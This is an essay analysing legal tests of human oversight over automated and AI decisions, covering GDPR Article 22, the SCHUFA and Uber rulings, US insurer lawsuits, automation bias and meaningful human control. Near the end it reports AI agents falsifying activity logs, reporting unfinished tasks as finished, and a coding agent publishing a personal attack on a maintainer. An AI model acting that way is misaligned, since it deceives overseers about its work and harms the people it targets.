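Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The refusal of an online loan application is a standard example. There are three exceptions:

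1. The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

Under the first and third exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put her side and contest the decision.

A German woman, known in court as OQ, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

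The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this division of labour on 7 December 2023. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, it reasoned as follows:

1. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person significantly.
2. The word "decision" is broad enough to include a score that predicts whether someone will repay a loan.
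3. SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically.
4. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low, so the score affected the applicant significantly.
5. Where a lender draws strongly on a score, calculating the score is therefore itself an automated decision. It is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

The CJEU judges were worried that treating the bank as the only decision-maker would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

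This is a sensible way to stop two companies from each claiming that the other made the decision, but it stretches the meaning of "decision". According to a 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, it is less clear that a score can be a decision. SCHUFA did not know whether OQ would ask for €500 or €50,000, and it could not grant or refuse her a loan. The CJEU in effect treated sufficiently strong influence as decision-making. It did not specify how strong the influence must be, so a bank that refuses 70% of applicants with low scores cannot be sure whether those scores count as decisions.

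The CJEU also did not have to examine what anyone at the bank did, because it relied on the German court's finding about results. A bank employee might have read each file carefully and still refused almost everyone with a low score, because people with low scores often have other problems too. If a lender disputed such a finding, a court would presumably have to examine how its staff reached their decisions.

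### The drivers whom Uber dismissed

In three linked judgments of 4 April 2023 against the taxi platforms Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers. In one, four drivers wanted to know how Uber had decided to close their accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision, so the drivers first had to show that the decisions were solely automated.

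Uber replied that staff in its risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before dismissing them. The review took place in Kraków, far from where the drivers worked.

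The reviewer's failure to speak to the driver matters more than it might in a loan case. Software can detect that a driver often accepted and then cancelled trips, but the reason may be fraud or passengers who kept failing to appear. A reviewer who sees the same data as the program and doesn't question the driver can check the program's calculations but is unlikely to discover an innocent explanation.

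The drivers won less than some accounts imply. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court held that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, but that the fourth had not shown enough. The ruling concerned information, so it did not automatically restore anyone's account.

Uber then gave two drivers more information about the human review, which the court had already dismissed as symbolic. In October 2023 the District Court of Amsterdam held that this did not comply with the order. The penalty of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

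### Britain relaxes the rule

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has replaced its version of Article 22. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, fully in force since 5 February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work.

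The Act does not define "meaningful" or specify how much profiling is too much. Ministers can make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that declare human involvement meaningful or not in particular kinds of case. This could produce clear rules, but a minister could also declare a fairly superficial review meaningful because that suits a government department.

A separate rule for the intelligence services helps to show what "meaningful" adds to the ordinary test. Under that rule, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. An officer who approves every recommendation unread has had that opportunity, so his decisions are not entirely automated under the rule. They should still fail the ordinary test, because Parliament probably would not have used different words for the same requirement.

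The consequences of failing the test have also changed. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British bank may now let a program refuse loans by itself if it tells applicants about such decisions and lets them make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The stricter rule now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin. Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in evidence to Parliament that the change removes a right people had against all other automated decisions.

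Under the old rule, a lender whose staff rubber-stamped refusals might have been breaking the law simply by refusing. Under the new one, its mistake is withholding the safeguards, which is easier to put right. A lender could also admit that no human is involved and offer an appeal. That may serve applicants better than a sham review, as long as the person who hears the appeal does more than look at the same score again. The Act is weak on this point. When the police postpone the safeguards, for example to avoid alerting a suspect, they must later reconsider the decision with "meaningful human involvement", but ordinary organisations need only provide "human intervention".

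On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* calls the change, together with new freedom to reuse data for AI, the most significant departure from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

The divergence would shrink if the EU did something similar, as the European Commission proposed in November 2025 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a conditional permission. The member states resisted. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a compromise draft from April, keeps the prohibition but makes the contract exception easier to use. Under the draft, an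 automated decision may be necessary even if a human could have taken it. This rules out the strict reading that an automated decision is never *necessary* for a loan because a bank could always hire more staff.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament is expected to settle its position in February, and that Parliament and the member states will then negotiate with the Commission. Until they agree, Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment apply unchanged.

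### Insurers whose doctors approve refusals

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, so patients who suspect that a program refused their insurance claims have had to look for a promise that a person would decide, and have often found one in their policies.

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* concerns PxDx, a program that compares a treatment with a list of diagnoses that the insurer Cigna thinks justify it. If the two do not match, the claim goes to one of Cigna's doctors for refusal. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The patients who brought the case in California repeated the allegation.

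Cigna says that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment, and that nobody goes without care, since the treatment has already taken place. Cigna could also use the argument that succeeded for the British tax authority in *Rogers and Shaw*, that qualified people wrote the criteria and the computer merely found the cases that met them. PxDx is a deterministic program, so its list does record somebody's medical opinion. But that opinion is about a type of treatment, not a patient, and a mismatch may mean only that a receptionist typed the wrong code.

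In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case but let the rest continue. The patients' health plans left questions of medical necessity to a medical director, and Drozd thought it plausible that Cigna had contradicted the plans' wording by relying on PxDx. He did not decide how long a doctor must spend on a claim. But very few people would say that someone had *determined* a medical question in 1.2 seconds, and an average that low leaves little time to read even the difficult claims carefully.

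*Lokken v. UnitedHealth* is more about whether employees had the authority to depart from a program's estimate than whether they had the time. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, alleges that the company stopped paying for his care too early because of such an estimate. UnitedHealth replies that the program is only a guide and that its doctors make the decisions. But the complaint alleges that employees had to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's estimate, which is a margin of about four hours on an estimate of 17 days. If the allegation is true, even an excellent nurse with the whole file and plenty of time may not have been free to reach her own conclusion.

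Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the family's claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law displaced them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue because UnitedHealth's policy documents said its clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A court could resolve those claims by comparing what the company promised with what its staff did, without ruling on AI in general.

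Neither ruling found that the insurer had done what the patients allege. Both suits also depend on the insurer's documents promising a human decision, and an insurer can remove that promise. A statute is harder to avoid. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or another qualified professional to make the decision when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary.

### Tickets that an officer approved with a click

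In *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014), a Florida appeal court examined a review in which a public officer was the one clicking. The city of Hollywood, Florida, had hired a company to run its red-light cameras:

1. The company's staff looked at the pictures and sent the city those that seemed to show an offence.
2. A city officer looked at each of these and clicked "accept" or "reject".
3. If she clicked "accept", the company's computers produced a notice and, if the car's owner did not pay, a ticket carrying her signature and badge number.
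4. The company posted the ticket and sent the details to the court.

Florida law allowed only officers to issue such tickets. The appeal court held that the company was in effect issuing them, because it chose which cases the officer saw and prepared a ticket that she never read. The court upheld the dismissal of Arem's ticket.

The court's reasoning was stronger about the ticket than about the choice of pictures. If the company discarded 900 harmless pictures out of 1,000, the drivers in the other 100 lost nothing, and an officer still looked at each of those pictures. It mattered to Arem whether the officer looked properly at his. Running a red light is also much easier to judge from a picture than medical necessity is from a billing code, so an officer who clicks after a few seconds may still have made a real decision.

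The Florida Supreme Court took a similar view in 2018, when it upheld another city's camera scheme in *Jimenez v. State*. It held that a company could sort pictures under the city's written guidelines, as long as an officer decided whether there had been an offence. *Arem* is therefore no longer a safe authority against sorting by a contractor, or presumably by a program. Sorting is still worrying when being left out is itself the harm, as when a program ranks job applicants and the recruiter opens only the first 20 applications.

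### What people do with a program's advice

Psychologists who study automation bias have reason to doubt the assumption behind these tests, that a competent person with time and authority will catch a program's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, and it also affects drivers supervising Autopilot.

Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job. Participants saw the CVs of equally qualified white and non-white men, often with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. They chose both groups at about the same rate when the recommendations were neutral or absent. When the recommendations favoured one race, so did the participants, even though they could read the CVs and were free to disagree. They followed severely biased recommendations in up to 90% of cases. The participants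 were online volunteers, so professional recruiters might do better because their careers are at stake, or worse because they have more CVs to read.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial in which expertise did not keep doctors from being misled by faulty AI advice. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted mistakes in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7).

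That difference probably overstates how much the bad advice misled the first group. The other doctors had good advice, which may have helped them and so accounted for part of the gap. A third group with no advice would have separated the two effects. But the distinction matters little to a patient who depends on the doctor to catch the program's mistakes.

An earlier Dutch project suggests that the problem may not be unique to machines. In experiments with 605 and 904 participants, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave people a prediction and told them it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. People were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. If that is right, a manager who approves a trusted colleague's recommendations may be examining them no more carefully than Helen examines the program's.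 The law tolerates this because the colleague has already exercised human judgement, whereas nobody has if Helen merely agrees with a program.

These results make it hard to defend a test based only on what the reviewer was *able* to do. The doctors had the competence, information and authority, and many still missed planted mistakes. To judge whether a review is real, a court needs some evidence of which mistakes reviewers actually catch.

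### What a low override rate proves

The most tempting evidence is the override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer rejects the program's output. If a bank's reviewer has confirmed 980 of the program's last 1,000 outputs, a rejected applicant will argue that she approves them without real review, while the bank will argue that the program is usually right.

Both could be right about the same number. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, and compare Helen with two colleagues who handled the same applications.

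| Reviewer | Overrides | Mistakes corrected | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen reads every file | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Tom confirms everything | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Raj overrides 20 at random to look busy | 20 | 0 or 1 | about 39 |

Helen missed four of the program's mistakes and added four of her own. Raj overrode the program at exactly the same rate as Helen, but the applicants would have been better off with Tom than with Raj. Requiring a minimum override rate would give a regulator more reviewers like Raj.

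A rate of zero over thousands of cases is more suspicious, because few programs are perfect. Even then, a court needs some idea of how often the program is wrong. Appeals are a poor guide to that. The Lokken complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their refusals, and that nine out of ten of those appeals succeeded. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. This would show that UnitedHealth made at least 18 mistakes and suggest that there were more, but it would not show that 90% of all the refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

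An organisation can collect better evidence fairly cheaply. It can add known mistakes to the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch, as airports do by projecting images of fake weapons onto the X-rays of passengers' bags. It can also give a random sample of files to people who have not seen the program's answers, and compare their decisions with the program's. The first method measures the reviewer and the second measures the program, whereas an override rate combines the two. If Helen catches 80% of the planted mistakes, her low override rate should no longer be a concern.

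The applicant cannot run these tests, so it seems fair to expect the bank to produce them once she has shown that its staff almost never disagree with the program. The Amsterdam court similarly held Uber's silence about its reviewers' qualifications against the company.

But even if the program's answers are correct, Tom's clicks are not a person's decisions under Article 22 or the mental-process test in *Pintarich*, because no person considered those answers. The program's accuracy can still affect compensation. An applicant whom the program rightly rejected probably lost no money because of Tom's inattention, so she could expect little or no compensation, although she could still insist that somebody read her file.

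## What the tests imply for claims of meaningful human control

A bank that employs Tom can truthfully say that a person approves every loan decision its program makes. It would have more trouble saying that the program is under "meaningful human control", because campaigners worried about weapons coined that phrase to exclude approvals like Tom's.

### How the phrase began

In March 2013 a British defence minister told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British arms-control campaign group Article 36, quoted a passage from the Ministry of Defence's own doctrine about a drone that finds a target and reports it to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire by itself, and that this could be entirely legal if its software properly assessed the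 laws of war. A minister could still call that human control, because somebody would have chosen the drone's mission.

Article 36 therefore demanded *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, which required at least three things:

- information about the target area, the likely effects of the attack and why the system suggested this target;
- a positive action by a person to start the attack;
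- accountability for the outcome on the part of the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack.

A few months later, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gave diplomats an example of control that was not meaningful, in which an operator presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else. The memo also describes shells that armies already had. A commander chooses an area, and the shell hits the first object there that gives off heat like a military vehicle's engine, which could be a tank or a school bus. The commander keeps some control by choosing a small area and a short time, so that she knows what else the shell might find. People can therefore control a machine partly in advance, by limiting what it can do.

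The phrase "meaningful human control" became less precise as it spread. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noticed that people were leaving out "over individual attacks". Without those words, it was unclear whether they meant control over a weapon, over its most important functions or over each attack. Claims of human control over AI agents are ambiguous in the same way. A company that can switch off its AI agent has some control over the agent, but may have had none over a particular purchase it made overnight.

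When critics called "meaningful" vague, Article 36 (2016) replied that any other adjective would be just as vague until governments specified what control required. That is true, so the phrase settles very little by itself. The group also worried that commanders would stretch the word "attack" until one approval covered a long operation over a wide area. Companies could stretch "decision" in the same way, by approving a policy once and describing the next 10,000 refusals as human decisions.

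### What governments promise instead

The US Defense Department avoids the word "control". Its directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is easier to meet than control over each attack, because a commander can exercise judgment when she launches a weapon even if she cannot call it back. The British government has objected to weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*. Involvement is an even weaker standard, because an operator who presses the fire button is involved.

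*Autonomous control is human control*, a post on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog, makes a serious argument for the looser wording. It argues that attackers can sometimes meet their legal duties by relying on a weapon's autonomous functions, and that a person who decides to rely on a process written into software controls the weapon through that process. The argument is convincing for a shell that searches a small field for one kind of engine, but much less so for a learned model, because the person using it may not know what process she is relying on.

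The disagreement has become more urgent now that the Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command. Yet Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

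Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more specific than the American directive. It applies to civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The oversight must also suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

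However, Article 14 mostly lists things that a person must be *able* to do. Someone may have all these abilities but too many files to review each one properly. The requirement that oversight suit the context could cover that problem, but a court would have to decide how much time per file is enough.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), gives the most exact definition of the term. It sets out two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

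A system satisfies the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons for and against acting, and to the facts those reasons depend on. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or facts had been different. One of the paper's examples is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It would have called a husky in snow a wolf, so it was tracking the snow and not the animal. An insurer's program could be right for equally bad reasons, for instance if it refused a clinic's claims because the clinic had often sent in poor ones before.

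Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may hold her responsible for it. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person has both kinds of understanding, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

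Neither condition requires a person to approve every act. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good behaviour, so the phrase is less reassuring than companies may want it to be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. An insurer that successfully designed a program to refuse valid claims would also have meaningful control over the program.

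The definition also leaves open whose reasons count and how broad they are. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose AI agent answers her email. It declines low-priority meetings, as she asked, and each refusal looks sensible. But over a week, the refusals cut one of her students off from supervision. The agent followed her instruction about meetings but not her commitment to her students, which she never wrote down. She would not discover this by approving the messages one at a time.

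### Answerable without being able to steer

"Humans remain in control" can mean that a person or company will answer in court for what a system does, or that somebody could actually steer the outcome. Article 36 joined the two ideas from the start by making accountability part of control, but the law often separates them.

The clearest example of liability without control is the British insurer that must pay first when a self-driving car injures someone. An employer pays for the harm when a usually careful employee is careless once, and a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect even if it took every reasonable precaution to avoid it. Keith Baker was guilty of speeding in Kansas even if his cruise control had stuck.

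These rules exist partly to compensate injured people and to encourage precautions. A legislature can therefore hold liable whoever can pay, insure against the harm or reduce it over time, without finding that this person could have prevented a particular accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that civil liability may need only a fairly simple causal link, whereas criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The two meanings of control therefore differ less as the possible punishment becomes more severe. Baker was fined $10, while prosecutors had to show what Michael Coscia intended his trading program to do before a court could imprison him.

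A company can also control an action without being answerable for it under a particular statute. In the Amazon case, Perplexity's servers chose the clicks, but the Ninth Circuit thought the shopper was probably the one who accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity was therefore not answerable under that statute, even though it was in control, at least in the ordinary sense.

One might object that answerability always depends on some earlier ability to steer. A drunk driver may be unable to drive properly when he crashes, but he could have stayed sober. Baum and colleagues argue similarly that a person who delegates work to an AI agent owes an explanation for harm within her area of responsibility even if she did everything right, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. She may not deserve blame if she has a good justification or excuse. The supplier may also owe a full explanation,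 because one party's responsibility does not reduce another's.

This is a good account of why someone should have to answer, though it leaves others to decide who pays. But an earlier chance to take precautions may be a very limited form of control. A company that can only switch an AI agent on or off is like a bus passenger who could have avoided the journey but did not choose the route.

### Six hundred refusals a day

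Suppose a health insurer's AI agent sends Nadia, an experienced nurse, 600 proposed refusals a day. If she works an eight-hour shift without a break, she has 48 seconds for each. She sees the patient's file but no reasons for the refusal, and she can overrule the agent. The insurance policy promises that a qualified clinician will decide whether treatment is medically necessary.

On Tuesday the AI agent proposes refusing Daniel's knee operation. His surgeon had written that six months of physiotherapy had failed, but the AI agent misread the scanned letter. Nadia does not reach the letter, which is on page 31, and confirms the refusal. The five questions that courts ask have different answers:

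1. *Who did the act?* The insurer refused the claim. It made the contract with Daniel, and neither Nadia nor the AI agent is a party to it.
2. *Who was in control?* Several people had some control. Nadia could have stopped this refusal, but her managers chose the software and the number of files, and could have hired more nurses. The software supplier may have been the only one able to improve how the AI agent reads scanned letters.
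3. *On whose behalf did it happen?* Everything happened on the insurer's behalf. Nadia is its employee, and it used the AI agent to do its own work.
4. *Who knew or intended what?* Nobody knew that this refusal was wrong. Daniel does not need to prove knowledge to claim what the policy owes him, but he would for most claims of fraud. The managers did know about the 48 seconds, which follow from their own figures. That is knowledge of a poor process, not of a false statement to Daniel.
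5. *Did a person exercise the judgement that the policy promised?* Almost certainly not in Daniel's case, because Nadia did not read the evidence that mattered.

The answer to the last question may be different for other patients, because 48 seconds is only an average. Suppose 450 of the files are simple, for example because the patient's cover had ended, and take 20 seconds each. Nadia would finish them in two and a half hours, leaving five and a half for the other 150. If a difficult file takes ten minutes, she can read 33 of them properly. Even with perfect planning, then, she can decide only 483 claims herself. She would refuse the other 117 by clicking without properly reading the files, although the insurer is answerable for all 600 refusals.

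The philosophers' conditions also give a mixed result. The AI agent failed to track the reason that mattered to Daniel, since the surgeon's letter should have changed its recommendation if read correctly. Whether the insurer meets the tracing condition depends on its managers. If only the supplier knew that the AI agent often misreads scans, and only the managers believed they were responsible for refusals, then the supplier and the managers are in the same position as the programmers and commanders.

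### Changing one fact at a time

In each version below, the insurer refuses Daniel's claim on its own behalf, so it has to answer to him under the policy. The versions differ in who can control the decision.

Suppose Nadia can no longer overrule the AI agent and can only add a comment, which a manager reads a week later. She now has no control over the refusal, however long she spends on the file. The manager might have control if he read the file himself before the refusal took effect, but here he reads her comment a week too late. The change could also affect the question of what the insurer knew, because managers who deliberately remove a reviewer's power to correct mistakes can hardly say that they were relying on her to correct them.

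Suppose she has her power back and the screen also shows the AI agent's reason and the page it relied on. If the reason is that Daniel's cover ended on 3 March and the operation was on 9 March, she can check it in seconds. A statement that the file contains no record of physiotherapy is much harder to check, because she would have to search the whole file. Reasons help her most when they refer to something she can look up. A language model's explanation may also be plausible without accurately describing what produced the recommendation.

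Showing Nadia the reasons for refusals may improve the insurer's decisions but increase its legal risk. If she sees 20 refusals that rely on a rule the insurer has abolished and tells her manager, the insurer will find it difficult to say that it did not know about a twenty-first. This risk is a poor justification for hiding the reasons, because an insurer that hides them on purpose may look wilfully blind.

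In a third version, the AI agent sends the refusals immediately and reports to Nadia afterwards. No clinician has decided anything when Daniel receives his letter, so the insurer has broken its promise even if Nadia reverses the refusal that evening. Daniel may already have cancelled the operation by then. British data protection law might still allow some such refusals with the right safeguards, though the stricter rule for health data would be an obstacle here.

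Reporting afterwards could still give the insurer more control over the system as a whole. Suppose Nadia examines a random 60 refusals, at eight minutes each, instead of looking at all 600. She would probably notice within days that the AI agent misreads scanned letters, and if she could suspend it, she could prevent hundreds of mistakes. Baum and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which a person sets limits and priorities in advance, specifies when the AI agent must stop and ask, and revises the instructions after inspecting what it did. But reviewing a sample would not help Daniel if his refusal was among the 540 Nadia never saw, and it would not satisfy a rule that a clinician must decide every claim.

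### The reviewer who takes the blame

When Daniel complains, the insurer may say that a nurse made a mistake. Madeleine Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral* crumple zone is a person who had little control over an automated system but absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the system's reputation.

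Elish's examples include two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel went out because a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane by hand and stalled it. Elish thought public accounts of such accidents concentrated on the operators' errors and paid too little attention to how the systems had contributed to them.

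Civil law often protects someone like Nadia, because Daniel will claim against the insurer, which promised him the cover and has the money to pay. Her employer may still dismiss her, and a professional regulator might investigate. She is most at risk in criminal law, because nobody else can serve her sentence. After the fatal crash in Arizona, prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but Rafaela Vasquez was charged and pleaded guilty.

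The idea of a crumple zone does not excuse every operator. The Chinese driver who fooled his car's monitoring system and fell asleep in the passenger seat deserved his punishment. It would help to ask whether a careful person in the same job and conditions could have prevented the harm. The driver could have stayed sober and awake, whereas even a careful nurse cannot read 600 medical files in a day.

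Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think operators have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do their job properly, and that designers must make this check possible. Nadia could see on her first morning that 48 seconds was too little time. It seems fair to expect her to tell her managers, but if they do nothing, they should bear most of the responsibility.

### Should the law stop relying on human oversight?

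Ben Green goes further than Elish. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot supervise algorithms as the policies expect, which the research on automation bias also suggests. He added that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty software, because an agency can point to the human who checks the algorithm instead of defending the algorithm itself. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

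Baum and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger in their own approach, since an organisation can set written limits and carry out regular inspections just for show. They conclude that organisations should wait to deploy a high-risk AI agent if nobody can properly oversee it with present methods.

One reply to Elish and Green is that liability deters carelessness even if the liable party could not have prevented the particular mistake. This is persuasive for the insurer, which can change Nadia's workload, but hardly for Nadia, who can't. Even the insurer may not be deterred much. Suppose 30 of the 600 daily refusals are wrong and each wrong refusal saves it £2,000, or £60,000 a day in total. If one in ten of the wrongly refused patients complains and the insurer pays only what it owed them, it pays £6,000 and keeps £54,000. Hiring more nurses would make financial sense only if the insurer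 expected penalties, many more complaints or serious damage to its reputation.

Compensation is a better reason to hold the insurer answerable, regardless of who controlled the decision. If Daniel had to identify a person who could have prevented the mistake, he might lose because the insurer had divided the work so finely that nobody could have. But paying him does not show that anyone controlled the system, and it does not undo the months of pain while he waited for the operation.

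The best reply to Green is that people who fail at one kind of supervision may do well at another. Checking 600 files at speed makes inattention very likely. Nadia would have a better chance of catching mistakes if she checked a sample of 60 files, with some mistakes planted among them, and had the authority to suspend the AI agent. The insurer could gather the evidence Green demands by measuring how many mistakes she finds under each arrangement.

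Weak oversight can also be worth keeping. If Nadia catches only six of the 30 wrongful refusals each day, those six patients are better off. But the insurer should describe her work as a check that catches a fifth of wrongful refusals, and should not tell patients that a nurse decided their claims.

### Evidence that someone was steering

An insurer that wants to prove actual control needs more than Nadia's name on the refusals. The following evidence would help:

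- written limits from before the AI agent started work, showing what it was allowed to do, who set the limits and who could withdraw its authority;
- tests in which the insurer changed a relevant fact in a file, such as the length of a patient's physiotherapy, and the recommendation changed appropriately, but changing an irrelevant fact made no difference;
- proof that a particular manager had read the test results, knew the AI agent's usual mistakes and accepted responsibility for its use;
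- the time that reviewers spent on simple and difficult files, and how many planted mistakes they caught;
- a trial in which somebody stopped the AI agent, with a record of how long this took and how many refusals went out in the meantime;
- records of what managers changed after the first complaints.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends keeping a record of who acted on an AI system's output, who could have overruled it and what happened. It also compares handing control to an AI agent with granting a power of attorney, which is in writing, names a person, sets limits and can be revoked by the grantor. According to the paper, people give AI agents control today without any of these protections. That is a little too sweeping, since some users do set limits, but the comparison is a useful test of whether they have set them clearly.

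An AI agent's log may be the most detailed evidence of who directed it. Yao would use such logs to find the point at which an agent departed from what its user had authorised. In one of the paper's cases, a coding agent reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer after he rejected its code. Its operator had given it broad freedom, including to write a blog, and had not read the post. A log might show whether the operator's instructions encouraged hostility or the agent became hostile unprompted. Either way, it would show how much the operator contributed to the post, but not that he controlled it.

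A court should not accept such a log uncritically. *Who Can Say No?* notes that in July 2026, AI agents under evaluation falsified their activity logs. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents reported finishing tasks that the underlying system showed were unfinished. The insurer should therefore keep an independent record that the AI agent cannot alter, such as the email server's record of which refusals it sent and when.

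Even an accurate technical record may not show what a court needs to know. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current systems can establish that an AI agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that permission was legally valid. A record that the AI agent used Nadia's password shows that the software let it in, but not that she knew about the refusal or that the insurer had authorised her to delegate her medical judgement.

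Good evidence of control can also hurt the company that produces it. If managers read a weekly report on the AI agent's mistakes, the insurer can use it to show that they could direct the agent. Daniel can use the same report to show that they knew about the misread letters and carried on. An insurer may therefore be tempted to promise control in its advertising and plead ignorance in court. But the promise could itself be challenged as misleading. California is already suing OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public about how strictly it controlled its tests.
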